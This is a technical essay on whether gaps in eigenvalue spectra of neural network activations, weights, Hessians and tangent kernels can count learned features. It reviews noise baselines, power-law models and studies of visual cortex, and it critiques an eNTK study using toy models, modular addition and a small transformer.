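An untrained network with random weights preserves much of the structure of its inputs, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations. If an eigenvalue is large both before and after training, training did not create it, but the trained network may still use its direction. Training can also remove structure. In a small transformer trained on synthetic sequences, Cagnetta and Acevedo found that activations were initially equally correlated at every distance between positions, because attention was spread almost evenly over the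 sequence. Training removed this shared component, so a noise threshold based on the untrained network's eigenvalues can be too high.

A score far above a theoretical baseline may also mean little when most candidates score that high. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how well the output of one attention head in GPT-2 matches the input of another, and compares the result with random rotations. One pair scored 15.7 standard deviations above the average of 4,000 rotations. The study nevertheless selects connections using an empirical baseline, the statistician Efron's term for a noise distribution estimated from the observed scores.

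Block permutation in stated coordinates seems the best default baseline for counting directions, with the untrained network as a second comparison. Neither baseline tests whether the layer has exactly k features.

### A smooth hierarchy can also produce outliers

All these baselines treat outliers and bulk as different things. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (Fleig, 2026) describes a model in which the same set of features produces both.

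The activations are again x = f₁w₁ + … + fₖwₖ plus optional noise of variance σ². The feature values are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The directions are random, and each entry of the m-th direction has variance m^(−α). With α = 1, the second feature has half the variance of the first, and the third has a third. The ratio of each feature's variance to the next one's falls smoothly towards 1, so no natural boundary separates strong features from weak ones. With α = 0, all the features are equally strong on average.

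If we rescale the data so that the average variance of a coordinate is 1, the m-th feature adds an average variance of

hₘ = d × m^(−α) / (S + σ²), where S = 1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + k^(−α)

along its direction. To find out whether this feature produces an outlier, Fleig leaves it out and calculates the bulk that the other features and the noise produce. An outlier exists at λ if that bulk has no eigenvalues around λ and

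hₘ × g(λ) × (1 + γA(λ)) = 1

Here, as in the derivation of the detection threshold, g(λ) is the average of 1/(λ − ν) over the eigenvalues ν of the remaining data, and A(λ) is the average of ν/(λ − ν). When λ is far above the bulk, g(λ) is close to 1/λ and A(λ) is close to zero, so the outlier lies near hₘ.

With 400 dimensions, 800 samples, 300 features and no noise, the number of outliers depends on how steeply the variances fall.

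| Exponent α | Outliers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 13 |
| 2 | 17 |

Every row has 300 features. For α = 1, the first three add variances of about 64, 32 and 21. The eighth adds 8.0 and produces an outlier, while the ninth adds 7.1 and merges with the bulk. In the model, the eighth feature differs from the ninth only in being slightly stronger. The largest drop and the largest ratio both come after the first eigenvalue, so rules based on them would count one feature.

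The usual detection threshold is meant for a few features of fixed strength against a separate noise background, so it does not apply here. If we took the average variance of 1 as the noise level, we would use a threshold of √γ = 0.71 and predict outliers for about 90 features when α = 1. In this model, each feature has to stand out from a bulk formed by weaker features, some of which are almost as strong. Adding noise reduces the number of outliers further.

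The number of features can also change greatly with little effect on the top of the spectrum. For α = 1.5, Fleig found nearly the same leading outliers with 300 features and with 16,000, and only a modest shift with 20. For α = 0.3, the single outlier disappears when the number of features rises from 300 to 16,000, and the spectrum comes close to the Marchenko-Pastur law. Each activation is then a sum of thousands of small contributions, none dominant, so it behaves like a normally distributed random number. A good Marchenko-Pastur fit is therefore consistent with a layer that represents thousands of weak features.

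Across 400 simulated datasets per setting, the average outlier positions matched the theory. The spread between datasets also matched, except for the outliers nearest the bulk, which varied more than predicted. For outliers far from the bulk, the standard deviation is about √(2/d + 2/n) times the eigenvalue, or 9% of it here.

Fleig offers the model as a baseline for data whose only structure is a power law. A researcher would fit the exponent and the noise level, then look for eigenvalues further from their predicted positions than the model explains. Because the baseline itself contains features, such eigenvalues would show structure beyond a smooth hierarchy, but their absence would not show that there are no features. Fleig has not yet compared the model with real data. He expects real spectra to often depart from a single power law, and thinks real noise may be stronger in some directions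 than in others.

### What better measurement showed in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists can separate signal from noise in a way that isn't possible with an ordinary trained network. A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same image, so they can show each image twice. Cross-validated principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance in the first set of responses, then measures both sets along those directions. For each direction, it averages the product of the two measurements over the images. Noise that is independent between the two viewings averages to zero, leaving the variance due to the images.

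Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded the responses of about 10,000 neurons in mice looking at natural images. The variance of the m-th component fell roughly as 1/m, with no gap that would indicate a number of features. Natural images have a power-law spectrum themselves, so the decay could have come from the inputs. The researchers whitened the images to remove that spectrum, and the decay remained. The same check would be useful for a neural network, because comparing it with an untrained copy alone does not show which features of the inputs matter.

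Other recordings gave similar results. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent near 1 in macaques, although with only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* finds a power law in brain scans of people looking at natural scenes.

The exact form of the decay in mice is now in dispute. Pospisil and Pillow re-examined it with more accurate estimates in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025). They found that two exponents fit better than one, and that the later components fall faster than Stringer and colleagues had reported, which makes the responses substantially lower-dimensional. But a change of slope is not a gap, and its location does not give a number of features.

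### A test for real activations

The following procedure combines these checks.

1. **Centre the activations.** Subtract the mean at each position if position is not of interest. Then look for coordinates or inputs that account for a large share of the variance, and repeat the analysis without them.

2. **Estimate the effective sample size.** If r₁, r₂, … are the correlations of the noise at distances of one sample, two samples and so on, a reasonable estimate is n/(1 + 2r₁² + 2r₂² + …). For the earlier example with correlations of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, this gives 2,400 instead of 4,000. The corresponding edge is 2.71, which is closer to the true value of 2.89 than 2.25 is, but still too low. For eigenvalues near the edge, it is safer to simulate noise with the measured correlations. Taking one token from each document avoids most of the problem, at the cost of needing many more documents.

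3. **Choose the baseline before looking at the spectrum.** State its hypothesis and, for permutation, the coordinates. Simulate or permute many times to get a limit for the largest noise eigenvalue.

4. **Plant artificial directions of known strength.** Choose a random direction, add a random multiple of it to each recorded activation, and check whether the count rises by one. Repeating this at different strengths shows how weak a direction the method can detect. For independent white noise with the running example's dimensions, theory predicts that the method would nearly always miss an excess variance of 0.4 and would find one of 0.7 about 97% of the time. The planted values should persist across tokens as the features of interest do. When every sample appears four times, a planted value copied along with its sample produces an outlier once its excess variance passes 1. A value drawn afresh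 for each row needs 1.6.

5. **Repeat at several sample sizes.** Increase the number of documents, not just the number of tokens from each one. In the running example, the count rises from three to four and then stays there. A count that keeps rising may reflect many weak features, as described earlier, or a slowly decaying spectrum.

6. **Measure the variance on held-out documents.** Find the eigenvectors in one set of documents and calculate the variance along them in another. In the running example, the first three sample eigenvalues of 10.28, 5.31 and 2.50 become about 9.7, 4.7 and 1.6 on new data. The largest noise eigenvalue falls from about 2.24 to 1, so the third feature is much easier to tell from noise. The two sets must not share documents. If each contained two copies of the same 1,000 samples, they would have identical covariances, and the noise eigenvalues would seem to replicate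 perfectly. Held-out data also cannot distinguish a feature from noise that really is stronger in one direction, because both keep their extra variance.

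## What do separate eigenvalues in weights, kernels and Jacobians count?

An eigenvalue that is clearly separate from a well-chosen baseline, called an outlier, still needs an interpretation. Artificial tasks help with this because their designers know what a network has to learn and can calculate which outliers training should produce. In the simplest task, the network learns one direction and gains one outlier. But the number of outliers also depends on the size of the training steps, the structure of the inputs and the number of outputs.

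### One learned direction, one outlier

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of N neurons. Neuron j has a weight vector wⱼ and computes σ(wⱼ·x) from the input x, where the activation function σ is fixed and nonlinear. The output is the sum of these values, each multiplied by a second-layer weight aⱼ. All the weights start random. The inputs are normally distributed noise in d dimensions, and the correct output y depends on the input only through its component along one direction β, so there is one feature to learn.

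Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed the first step of gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the error. The untrained network's output is close to zero, so its error on each input is close to y. The step therefore moves wⱼ by an amount proportional to

aⱼ × (average over the inputs of y σ′(wⱼ·x) x)

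The slope σ′ differs between neurons and inputs, but we can split it into its average and a fluctuation. The average part moves every neuron along the same vector q, the average of yx over the inputs, by an amount proportional to aⱼ. This part of the gradient has rank one because its columns are all multiples of q. The fluctuations point in many directions and mostly cancel. Ba and colleagues proved that their size relative to the whole gradient is at most of order (log n)²/√n.

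The trained weight matrix is then a random matrix plus one direction, much like the spiked model. Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, calculated when an outlier appears. The weights have one when θ² exceeds √(N/d), where θ is the product of the total learning rate, the average slope of σ and the length of q. This is the earlier threshold for excess variance, with N/d in place of d/n. The activation kernel on new inputs also has one outlier if the direction is strong enough to produce one there. Because only the total learning rate matters, a few small steps produce the same single outlier as one larger step.

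In a simulation of a network with 2,400 neurons, trained on 2,000 inputs in 1,600 dimensions, one outlier eigenvalue appeared at the predicted position. Its eigenvector was aligned with the correct outputs.

The count is right in this case, but q is only an estimate of β from a limited number of inputs. If the labels in that simulation were noise-free, the formulas would give an angle of about 43° between q and β, and a total learning rate of about 0.9 as the threshold for an outlier in the weights. Ba and colleagues proved that smaller steps also improve the predictions once the second layer is refitted, so a network can learn something about a direction without producing an outlier.

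### One learned direction, several outliers

Larger steps can produce more outliers from the same direction. After the step, neuron j receives its original random input z plus uⱼκ, where κ = β·x is the value of the feature and uⱼ is proportional to aⱼ and the step size. Its activation is

σ(z + uⱼκ) = σ(z) + σ′(z)uⱼκ + ½σ″(z)uⱼ²κ² + …

If we average each coefficient over z, the m-th term after σ(z) is a constant times uⱼᵐκᵐ. Since uⱼᵐ depends only on the neuron and κᵐ only on the input, each power of κ adds its own rank-one matrix to the activations.

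How many of them stand out depends on how the step size grows with the network's width N. Suppose it grows as N^(½ + ζ), and the numbers of inputs and dimensions grow in proportion to N. Then uⱼ is of order N^(ζ − ½), and the largest singular value of the m-th matrix is of order N^(1 − m(½ − ζ)). The random part has singular values of order √N, so the m-th term produces an outlier when ζ exceeds (m − 1)/(2m), unless its average coefficient is zero. There is one outlier at ζ = 0.2, two at ζ = 0.3 and three at ζ = 0.35. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) describes a result by Moniri and colleagues that agrees with this.

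The network has learned only one direction in its input. One could argue that κ and κ² are different features because they are different functions of the input, but a count that treats them separately can change with the learning rate alone.

Dandi and colleagues studied the largest useful steps, at ζ = ½, where this series has no last term. They suggest that some of the growing number of outliers merge with the bulk, and prove that the shape of the bulk changes. In their example, the bulk has a longer tail than before training.

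They also found "spurious spikes" that depend on the initial second-layer weights. In their model, these weights take only a few distinct values. The gradient step shifts neurons with the same value in the same way, so their average activation varies with κ. Each distinct value adds one outlier, so a network with four values has four outliers for a single learned direction. Subtracting each neuron's mean over the inputs would not remove these outliers, because the group averages vary from input to input.

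### Added directions that depend on the initial weights

The usual detection formulas assume that the added direction is independent of the random matrix. In a trained network it generally isn't, because the activations and gradients that make up each update depend on the initial weights.

For example, adding a rank-one matrix of strength 0.5 to a square random matrix whose largest singular value is 2 produces no outlier if the added direction is independent of the random matrix, because in that case an outlier appears only when the strength exceeds 1. If the added direction coincides with the random matrix's own leading singular vectors, the largest singular value rises to 2.5. Applying the formula for independent directions to that outlier would give a strength of 2, four times the true value.

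Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, derived a condition for outliers that accounts for the dependence. They calculated how the updates correlate with one another and how strongly they respond to changes in the initial weights. These quantities form a matrix that depends on a trial value z, and an outlier lies at each value of z where the determinant is zero. The predictions matched the largest eigenvalues in simulations of a network with three hidden layers.

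Every input in every training step could in principle add an outlier, but the updates mostly share a few directions, so the number stays small. Even when they are easy to count, a researcher can't convert their positions into feature strengths without knowing how training produced the outliers.

### Outliers for directions not yet learned

Some features don't appear in the average gradient. If y = (β·x)², the inputs x and −x have the same label, so yx averages to zero and the first gradient step gives no information about β. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, call such directions hard. They proved that, as d and n grow in proportion, the weights stay nearly orthogonal to these directions for any fixed number of steps.

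The information is in the curvature of the loss, the error that training minimises. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. For a single neuron it is a weighted covariance of the inputs,

(g₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + gₙxₙxₙᵀ)/n

where the weight gᵢ depends on the label and the neuron's current output. An input with a large label has a large component along β, so the weighting makes β differ from other directions. With enough data, this produces a negative eigenvalue below the bulk. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards along its eigenvector, which gives gradient descent a way to find β.

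The amount of data required depends on the activation function. For GeLU, a smooth function common in language models, the predicted threshold is about 6.0 inputs per dimension, or γ = 0.17. For a bounded function that is nearly quadratic around zero, it is 3.6 inputs per dimension. The best known efficient method needs 0.5, because it weights the inputs more effectively than training does. In simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions, the success rate rose sharply near both predicted thresholds. The theorem covers only the eigenvalues. A heuristic argument and these simulations support the link to what training eventually learns.

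The GeLU threshold also rises during training, from about 4.35 inputs per dimension at the start to 5.85 after ten steps. With five inputs per dimension, the outlier should therefore exist at first and disappear as the network fits the particular training inputs. In a simulation with that much data, the network did not learn β.

These outliers concern directions that the network has not yet learned, so they don't belong in a count of represented features. One direction can also produce several outliers. In a wide network, the part of the Hessian that determines its lowest eigenvalues has a separate block for each neuron, and the same direction can produce an outlier in many blocks, so a hundred neurons could have up to a hundred outliers for one feature. Montanari and Wang add that there may be other outliers whose eigenvectors are unrelated to any hard direction.

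### Outliers that exist before training

Outliers can also come from the data. Wang, Wu and Fan tracked these outliers through several layers of random weights. In one example, 5,000 inputs consist of noise plus three directions of strengths 2, 1.18 and 1, and every layer has 15,000 neurons. By their formulas, the inputs have three outliers, the first hidden layer has two and the second has one. Each random layer adds sampling noise, so the eigenvalues of weaker directions merge into the bulk one after another.

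They proved that the number of outliers can't increase with depth in such a network, but the proof excludes activation functions that create outliers of their own. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can do this. If the weights are independent standard normal numbers, the average of ReLU(w·x) over the neurons is close to the length of x divided by √(2π). Longer inputs therefore raise the activations of all the neurons together. This gives the activations a shared direction even if the inputs have no preferred direction, and centring doesn't remove it, because the length varies between inputs.

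An untrained copy of the network reveals both kinds of outlier, but comparing it with the trained network can mislead. Suppose the three-direction network has one outlier in its second hidden layer before training and three after. Training may have preserved two directions that random layers would have lost, rather than created two new features, since all three directions were in the inputs from the start. In an experiment with two or more layers and inputs from a simple mixture of classes, Wang, Wu and Fan found that the leading eigenvector's alignment with the class labels fell with depth before training but could rise with depth after 50 training steps.

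Also comparing the trained layer with the spectrum of the raw inputs would catch this case. That comparison would be less useful for images or text, where a property such as the presence of a face is a complicated function of the raw input and may not show up in its covariance.

### Counting outputs instead of features

In trained classifiers, the number of outlier eigenvalues often reflects the number of classes. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) found that most eigenvalues of the loss Hessian were near zero, and that the number of large ones was close to the number of classes. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) traced such outliers to each class's average gradient.

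A simplified calculation shows why. A large part of the Hessian is roughly an average of ggᵀ over the inputs, where g is a gradient for one input. Suppose there are C classes, a fraction p_c of the inputs belong to class c, and their gradients scatter around a mean m_c. The average is then

p₁m₁m₁ᵀ + … + p_C m_C m_Cᵀ + scatter

The sum over classes has rank at most C. If the class means are large compared with the scatter, about C eigenvalues are outliers, regardless of how many properties the network uses to tell the classes apart.

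Activation kernels can behave the same way. Nam, Mingard and colleagues (2024), in *Visualising Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, examined the last hidden layer of several common types of image classifier. They used the kernel's eigenfunctions, which extend its eigenvectors from the recorded inputs to all possible inputs. For most combinations of network and dataset, the number of dominant eigenfunctions matched the number of classes after a few passes through the training data.

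With C classes, the last layer needs at least C features. The target output for each class is a function that equals 1 on that class and 0 on the others. These C functions are orthogonal, so no smaller set can express them all. They also add up to 1 for every input, so centring the activations removes one dimension. After centring, a kernel that reflects only ten equally common classes would have nine nonzero eigenvalues.

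Nam and colleagues found the same pattern on random data, which suggests that it comes from the training process rather than from properties shared by inputs in the same class. This is strong evidence against treating the gap as a count of everything the network represents. The earlier layers of an image classifier may respond to edges, textures and shapes, even if its last hidden layer retains little information beyond the class.

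The pattern has exceptions. A fully connected network, in which each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, used significantly more eigenfunctions than classes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. More training data could reduce the number of eigenfunctions to the number of classes, while multiplying the network's output by a constant could increase it. An untrained copy of the network would not help to identify class outliers, because training creates them. A better control would be a copy trained on the same inputs with shuffled labels. If this copy had as many outliers, their number would not be evidence that the inputs in each class share properties.

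The eNTK can multiply the count further. If the network has C outputs, the Jacobian has C rows per input. The derivative of an output with respect to its own last-layer weights is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, and its derivative with respect to the other outputs' weights in that layer is zero. The last layer therefore contributes C identical copies of the activation kernel to the eNTK. If that kernel has three outliers and the network has ten outputs, this part of the eNTK has thirty outliers.

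Lauditi and colleagues recently found a similar dependence on outputs in the weights of deep linear networks, which have no activation function. In their model, a network with C outputs develops C outliers, and each output depends on one direction in the inputs. If that direction were a weighted sum of five separate properties, the output would still add only one outlier.

In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a few eigenvalues separated from the bulk, which stayed in place. Networks with 256 and 2,048 channels per layer behaved similarly. With many more outputs, this clear separation disappears.

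### Weight spectra with no edge

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, classified trained weight matrices by the eigenvalues of WᵀW. At one end of their scale, the spectrum still follows the Marchenko-Pastur law. With more learned structure, some eigenvalues separate from the bulk as outliers. Further along, the edge of the bulk blurs, and eventually the whole upper part of the spectrum follows a power law. They found outliers above a bulk mainly in small, older networks, and heavy tails in the larger networks of the time. They could move one small network through the whole sequence by reducing the batch size.

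A spectrum with a bulk and outliers gives a definite count, even if it is unclear what that count means, but in a power-law spectrum the count depends entirely on the cutoff. For example, if the k-th eigenvalue is 1/k times the largest, two eigenvalues are at least half as large as the first, ten are at least a tenth as large, and a hundred are at least a hundredth as large.

A large gap at the top of such a spectrum is also weak evidence of learned structure, because random matrices can produce one too. In some random matrices with heavy-tailed entries, the top eigenvalues behave like independent draws from a power law. For the power law in this example, the largest draw is more than twice the second largest in half of all samples.

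The shape of the spectrum need not reflect the task either. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) trained the same two-layer network with 1,500 neurons in four ways, on 2,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions. The correct output depended mainly on one direction and slightly on the length of the input. Gradient descent used all the inputs at each step, stochastic gradient descent used small batches, and Adam also adjusted the step size separately for each weight.

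| Training method | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5.0 | bulk unchanged | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | bulk unchanged | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22.0 | bulk and one outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | heavy tail | 0.211 |

The same task thus produced no outlier, one outlier or a spectrum without a clear edge. The two networks whose spectra changed also made better predictions, so the change is informative about learning. But Wang, Engel and colleagues also found that heavy tails in the weights do not by themselves cause good generalisation, although earlier work had linked the two. The long tail in the spectrum of the network trained with Adam also does not show that the network learned many features.

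In other networks, a large number of outputs may blur the edge. Lauditi and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet, which usually has 1,000 classes, and the bulk of its eigenvalue spectrum shifted while a tail grew beyond the original edge. The change was stronger in GPT-style language models of several widths, each trained on four billion tokens. None of these models' spectra fit the description of a fixed bulk with a few outliers.

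They reproduced the effect in a linear network whose number of outputs grows in proportion to its width. In this network, one training step adds a number of directions comparable to the size of the matrix, so the added part has a continuous spectrum and reshapes the bulk. The calculation covers only one step, so it is only a possible explanation of the effect in fully trained language models. In any case, one of these models had a width of only 768 but a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each with its own output, so a weight matrix of that width could not have a separate outlier for every token.

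## Did eigenvalue gaps give the right count in networks whose features are known?

A count is easiest to check in a network whose features are already known. Lin did this check for the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). In the first version of the study, from October 2025, Lin reported eigenvalue drops at the expected places in two small networks. Revisions in 2026 added a small transformer and then a pretrained language model.

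### From a trained network to a list of eigenvalues

In a network with several outputs, the kernel entry Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of output i on input x and output j on input x′. With n inputs and C outputs, the kernel is a four-index array of n²C² numbers. Calculating eigenvalues requires a square matrix, so Lin reduces the array in two ways. The per-class kernel compares inputs on a single output, so it is n-by-n. The flattened kernel has a row for every combination of input and output, so it is nC-by-nC. Either can also be restricted to the parameters of one layer to find which layer causes a drop.

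The reason to expect features in the leading eigenvectors comes from a formula for what a network learns,

f(x) ≈ K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

where X stands for the training inputs and y for their correct outputs. The formula is provably accurate when training barely changes the parameters and K is the kernel before training. Lin adopts the conjecture that it can also hold in other networks if K is the kernel after training. Tests have supported this in some cases, but nobody knows in general when it is true. If it holds and a few eigenvalues dominate, Lin argues, the leading eigenvectors should contain most of the information about how the network computes its outputs.

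A few dominant eigenvalues are not enough to justify the last step. On the training inputs, K and its inverse cancel, so the formula returns y whatever the eigenvalues are. If we keep only the r leading eigenvectors, it returns the part of y that lies along them. We lose the rest of y, which can be large even if the discarded eigenvalues are small.

Lin calls a drop a "cliff" if it is qualitatively large, which in practice means judging by eye. A footnote gives a more precise condition, that the drop be more than twice the average of the drops on either side. This condition is weak, since by a rough calculation about one in six drops in the middle of a pure-noise spectrum meets it. A pure-noise list of 841 eigenvalues would therefore have more than a hundred such drops. Lin relies mainly on the plots, where many drops are far larger than the condition requires, but does not test their size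 against a noise baseline.

### Fifty features and fifty outputs

The first experiment used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, in which a network squeezes k = 50 features through a smaller hidden layer and tries to reproduce them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each entry of x is one feature, which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The training error gives the i-th feature a weight of 0.8ⁱ, so later features matter less. Lin computed the flattened kernel on 500 inputs for three trained networks. One had 10 hidden units and features that were zero 30% of the time. The other two had features that were zero 90% of the time, one with 10 hidden units and the other with 40.

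All three spectra had two drops. One came at the number of features that the network could reconstruct, which Lin checked by counting the diagonal entries of WᵀW above 0.75. The other came at 50, the total number of features. An activation covariance could not have shown a drop at 50, because the hidden layer had only 10 units.

However, the network also has 50 outputs, one per feature, so a drop at 50 could reflect either the number of features or the number of outputs. The following calculation, which is not in Lin's paper, suggests that the outputs are enough to produce the drop.

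Suppose ten hidden units store the first ten features perfectly and the last forty columns of W are zero, so the hidden layer contains nothing about the other forty features. The network learns roughly this solution when features are seldom zero. The best it can do for each ignored feature is to output the feature's average. But the kernel measures how small parameter changes would affect the outputs, and changing a zero column of W would change the corresponding output by an amount that depends on the hidden activations. Even the forty constant outputs therefore have nonzero gradients. Because feature values are never negative, the gradients of one output on different inputs are similar. They scatter around a mean, as the gradients of each class did in the image classifiers discussed earlier, so there are fifty mean gradients, one for each output.

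For features that are zero 30% of the time, the eigenvalues divided by the number of inputs are as follows.

| Position | Eigenvalue | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | all the outputs together |
| 2 to 10 | 5.7 | reconstructed features |
| 11 to 49 | 1.4 | ignored features |
| 50 | 0.8 | ignored features |
| 51 onwards | 0.3 or less | differences between inputs |

The spectrum has clear drops after the tenth and fiftieth eigenvalues, as in Lin's experiment, although the hidden layer represents only ten features. If we omit twenty of the ignored outputs from the kernel, the second drop moves to thirty, while the network and its features stay the same. A drop at 50 is therefore not evidence that the network represents 50 features. This does not prove that the outputs caused the drops in all three real networks, because those networks differ from this idealised one, especially when features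 are rare and share hidden units.

The other drop is more convincing. It came at different places in different networks and agreed with a separate measurement from the weights.

Lin also compared the leading eigenvectors with the 50 features, after rescaling the kernel to allow for the unequal weights in the training error. The eigenvectors matched only the more important features under the rescaling that the theory suggests, but they matched nearly all the features one to one under a weaker rescaling. The weaker version reduces the contrast between the first and last outputs from a factor of about 56,000 to about 27. Lin found this setting by comparing the results with the known features, so a researcher who didn't already know the features would not know which setting to use. The eigenvectors are also partly matching outputs, because the vector representing each feature is zero except in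 the entries for that feature's own output.

The latest revision of Lin's paper, which the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference lists, no longer includes the toy model.

### A block of eigenvalues that exists before training

The second network adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a prime p. Lin's main example has p = 29, so both numbers run from 0 to 28 and there are 841 possible pairs. The network receives each number as a list of 29 entries, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. A hidden layer of 512 neurons squares its inputs, and 29 outputs stand for the possible answers. Lin trained the network on 70% of the pairs. It learned these first and began to answer the rest correctly only after about 90 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call grokking.

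Gromov derived weights that solve the task exactly in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). In this solution each neuron responds to a and b with waves of one frequency, such as cos(2πma/29) for frequency m, each shifted by some phase. Squaring the sum of two waves creates new ones, since

2 cos α cos β = cos(α + β) + cos(α − β)

The hidden layer therefore contains waves in a + b and a − b. The second layer combines neurons so that the waves in a + b reinforce each other at the correct answer and the waves in a − b cancel. Only frequencies 1 to 14 are distinct, and each has a sine and a cosine, so there are 28 waves in each of a, b, a + b and a − b.

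A theorem in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) supports using this as the reference. Under the theorem, a wide enough network with one hidden layer uses every frequency, and each neuron specialises in one. By its formula, 112 neurons are enough for two numbers and p = 29. But Mohamadi, Li and colleagues write in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's exact solution. The known features are therefore slightly less certain than Lin suggests, although the comparison below needs only the spaces that the waves span.

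The spectrum of the per-class kernel, averaged over outputs, had one large leading eigenvalue followed by two blocks of 56 eigenvalues. To compare a block with a family of 28 waves, Lin added up the squared inner products between the block's eigenvectors and the waves, scaled so that a score of 28 means the block contains the whole family. The first block scored 27.54 with the waves in a, and the second scored 26.53 with the waves in a + b. Random directions scored about 1.8, close to the 56 × 28/841 = 1.86 expected by chance. Lin concludes that the first block contains the waves in a and b, and the second those in a + b and a − b. Networks trained with p = 19, 23 and 31 also had two equal blocks, with 36, 44 and 60 eigenvalues per block respectively.

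The first block existed before training. Lin explains this with the formula for the first layer's part of the kernel, which has the inner product of the two inputs as a factor. This factor is 2 if the inputs are the same pair (a, b), 1 if they share only a or only b, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the formula is initially about the same for every choice of a and b. Shifting all the numbers by one therefore leaves the kernel almost unchanged, and waves are eigenvectors of any matrix with this symmetry.

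We can go further and calculate the eigenvalues. In a very wide network with independent random weights of equal variance, the rest of the formula also averages to a multiple of the inner product. The kernel is then proportional to the inner product squared, which is 4 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share one number and 0 for the others. This is the sum of three matrices: one with a 1 wherever the values of a agree, one with a 1 wherever the values of b agree, and twice the identity matrix. Each value of a occurs in 29 pairs, so the first matrix multiplies any function of a alone by 29. The second does the same for functions of b. The eigenvalues are therefore

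- 29 + 29 + 2 = 60 for the constant function
- 29 + 2 = 31 for functions of a alone or b alone that average to zero
- 2 for everything else.

A function of a has 29 values, and requiring them to average to zero leaves 28 free dimensions. The functions of b add another 28, for a total of 2(p − 1) = 56 dimensions. The calculation therefore gives one large leading eigenvalue, a block of 56 and a floor of 784 equal eigenvalues. It involves no training and makes no reference to addition, so subtraction, multiplication or random answers would produce the same block.

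The overlap of 27.54 doesn't show that the network favours waves either. The block contains nearly all the functions of a that average to zero, and functions such as "a is 7, minus its average" span this space as well as waves do. Waves depend on the order of the numbers, since a low-frequency wave must have similar values at 3 and 4. Renaming the numbers at random would therefore change the waves but leave the block the same. This fits a result by Mohamadi and colleagues, who proved that a kernel that treats every renaming of the numbers alike cannot generalise on this task unless the training set contains at least a constant fraction of all possible inputs, and that this applies to such networks early in training. Lin's suggestion that the initial kernel could have predicted the network's use of Fourier features (the waves) therefore seems too strong.

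The individual eigenvectors in the block do not match individual waves, because the block's eigenvalues are almost equal. Lin recovered the waves by finding the directions within the block that change least between a and a + 1, then those that change slightly more, and so on. These directions match the waves one to one, but in a space that contains every function of a with average zero, the procedure would find waves whatever the network had learned. If the numbers were put in a shuffled order, it would find waves in that order.

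### The block that appears with grokking

The second block is better evidence of learning because it was absent at the start and appeared when the network began to generalise. Lin found the same timing for the other values of p.

The size of this 56-direction block is still hard to interpret. The correct output for the answer c is 1 if a + b has remainder c when divided by 29, and 0 otherwise. After centring, the 29 correct outputs therefore span the same 28 dimensions as the waves in a + b, so half of the block could reflect the number of outputs, like the class-count outliers described earlier. The waves in a − b are more informative because they aren't needed for any output. They come from the hidden layer squaring its inputs. But in Gromov's solution they cancel before reaching the output, so the block would include 28 directions that the network represents but does not use.

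One could also describe the second block as 14 frequencies in each of two combinations of a and b, or as two families. The gap gives the number of dimensions, but whether the block has 56, 28, 14 or 2 features depends on how one defines a feature.

These eigenvalues also show why we can't assume that larger ones matter more to the output. Every function of a alone that averages to zero has a zero inner product with every correct output, because each value of a occurs exactly once among the pairs with a given answer. If we kept only the constant function and the first block, the formula for f(x) would give each answer the same score of 1/29 on every input. The second block, which has smaller eigenvalues, contains the information about which answer is correct.

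The eigenvalues of the second block rose suddenly at grokking, so a count based on the gap would rise from 56 to 112 (excluding the leading eigenvalue) at that point. The block's directions, however, changed gradually. Lin found that they began to align with the waves in a + b and a − b well before the network generalised and continued to do so afterwards. In the latest version of the paper, Lin reports that the alignment increases fastest near the onset of grokking.

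### Two frequencies and five directions

The transformer has one layer and learns the same addition task by a different method. It uses only a few of the 14 frequencies, called key frequencies, which depend on the random seed that sets the initial weights. Lin read them from the embedding matrix, which turns the input numbers into activations. The main run had two key frequencies, 1 and 12, each with a sine and a cosine, for a total of four dimensions.

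Without layer normalisation, the kernels of different layers differ in size by orders of magnitude, so Lin examined the kernels separately. In all four parts of the network that Lin plotted, the first drop came after the fifth eigenvalue. The five leading directions almost completely contained the expected four waves, with overlaps between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4. Random directions had overlaps of at most 0.16. Lin attributes the extra direction to a constant or something similar.

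This is the strongest result in the study. Fourteen frequencies can form 91 pairs, and nothing in the inputs or labels favours 1 and 12. A block of five that contains only these two frequencies must therefore reflect something this particular network learned.

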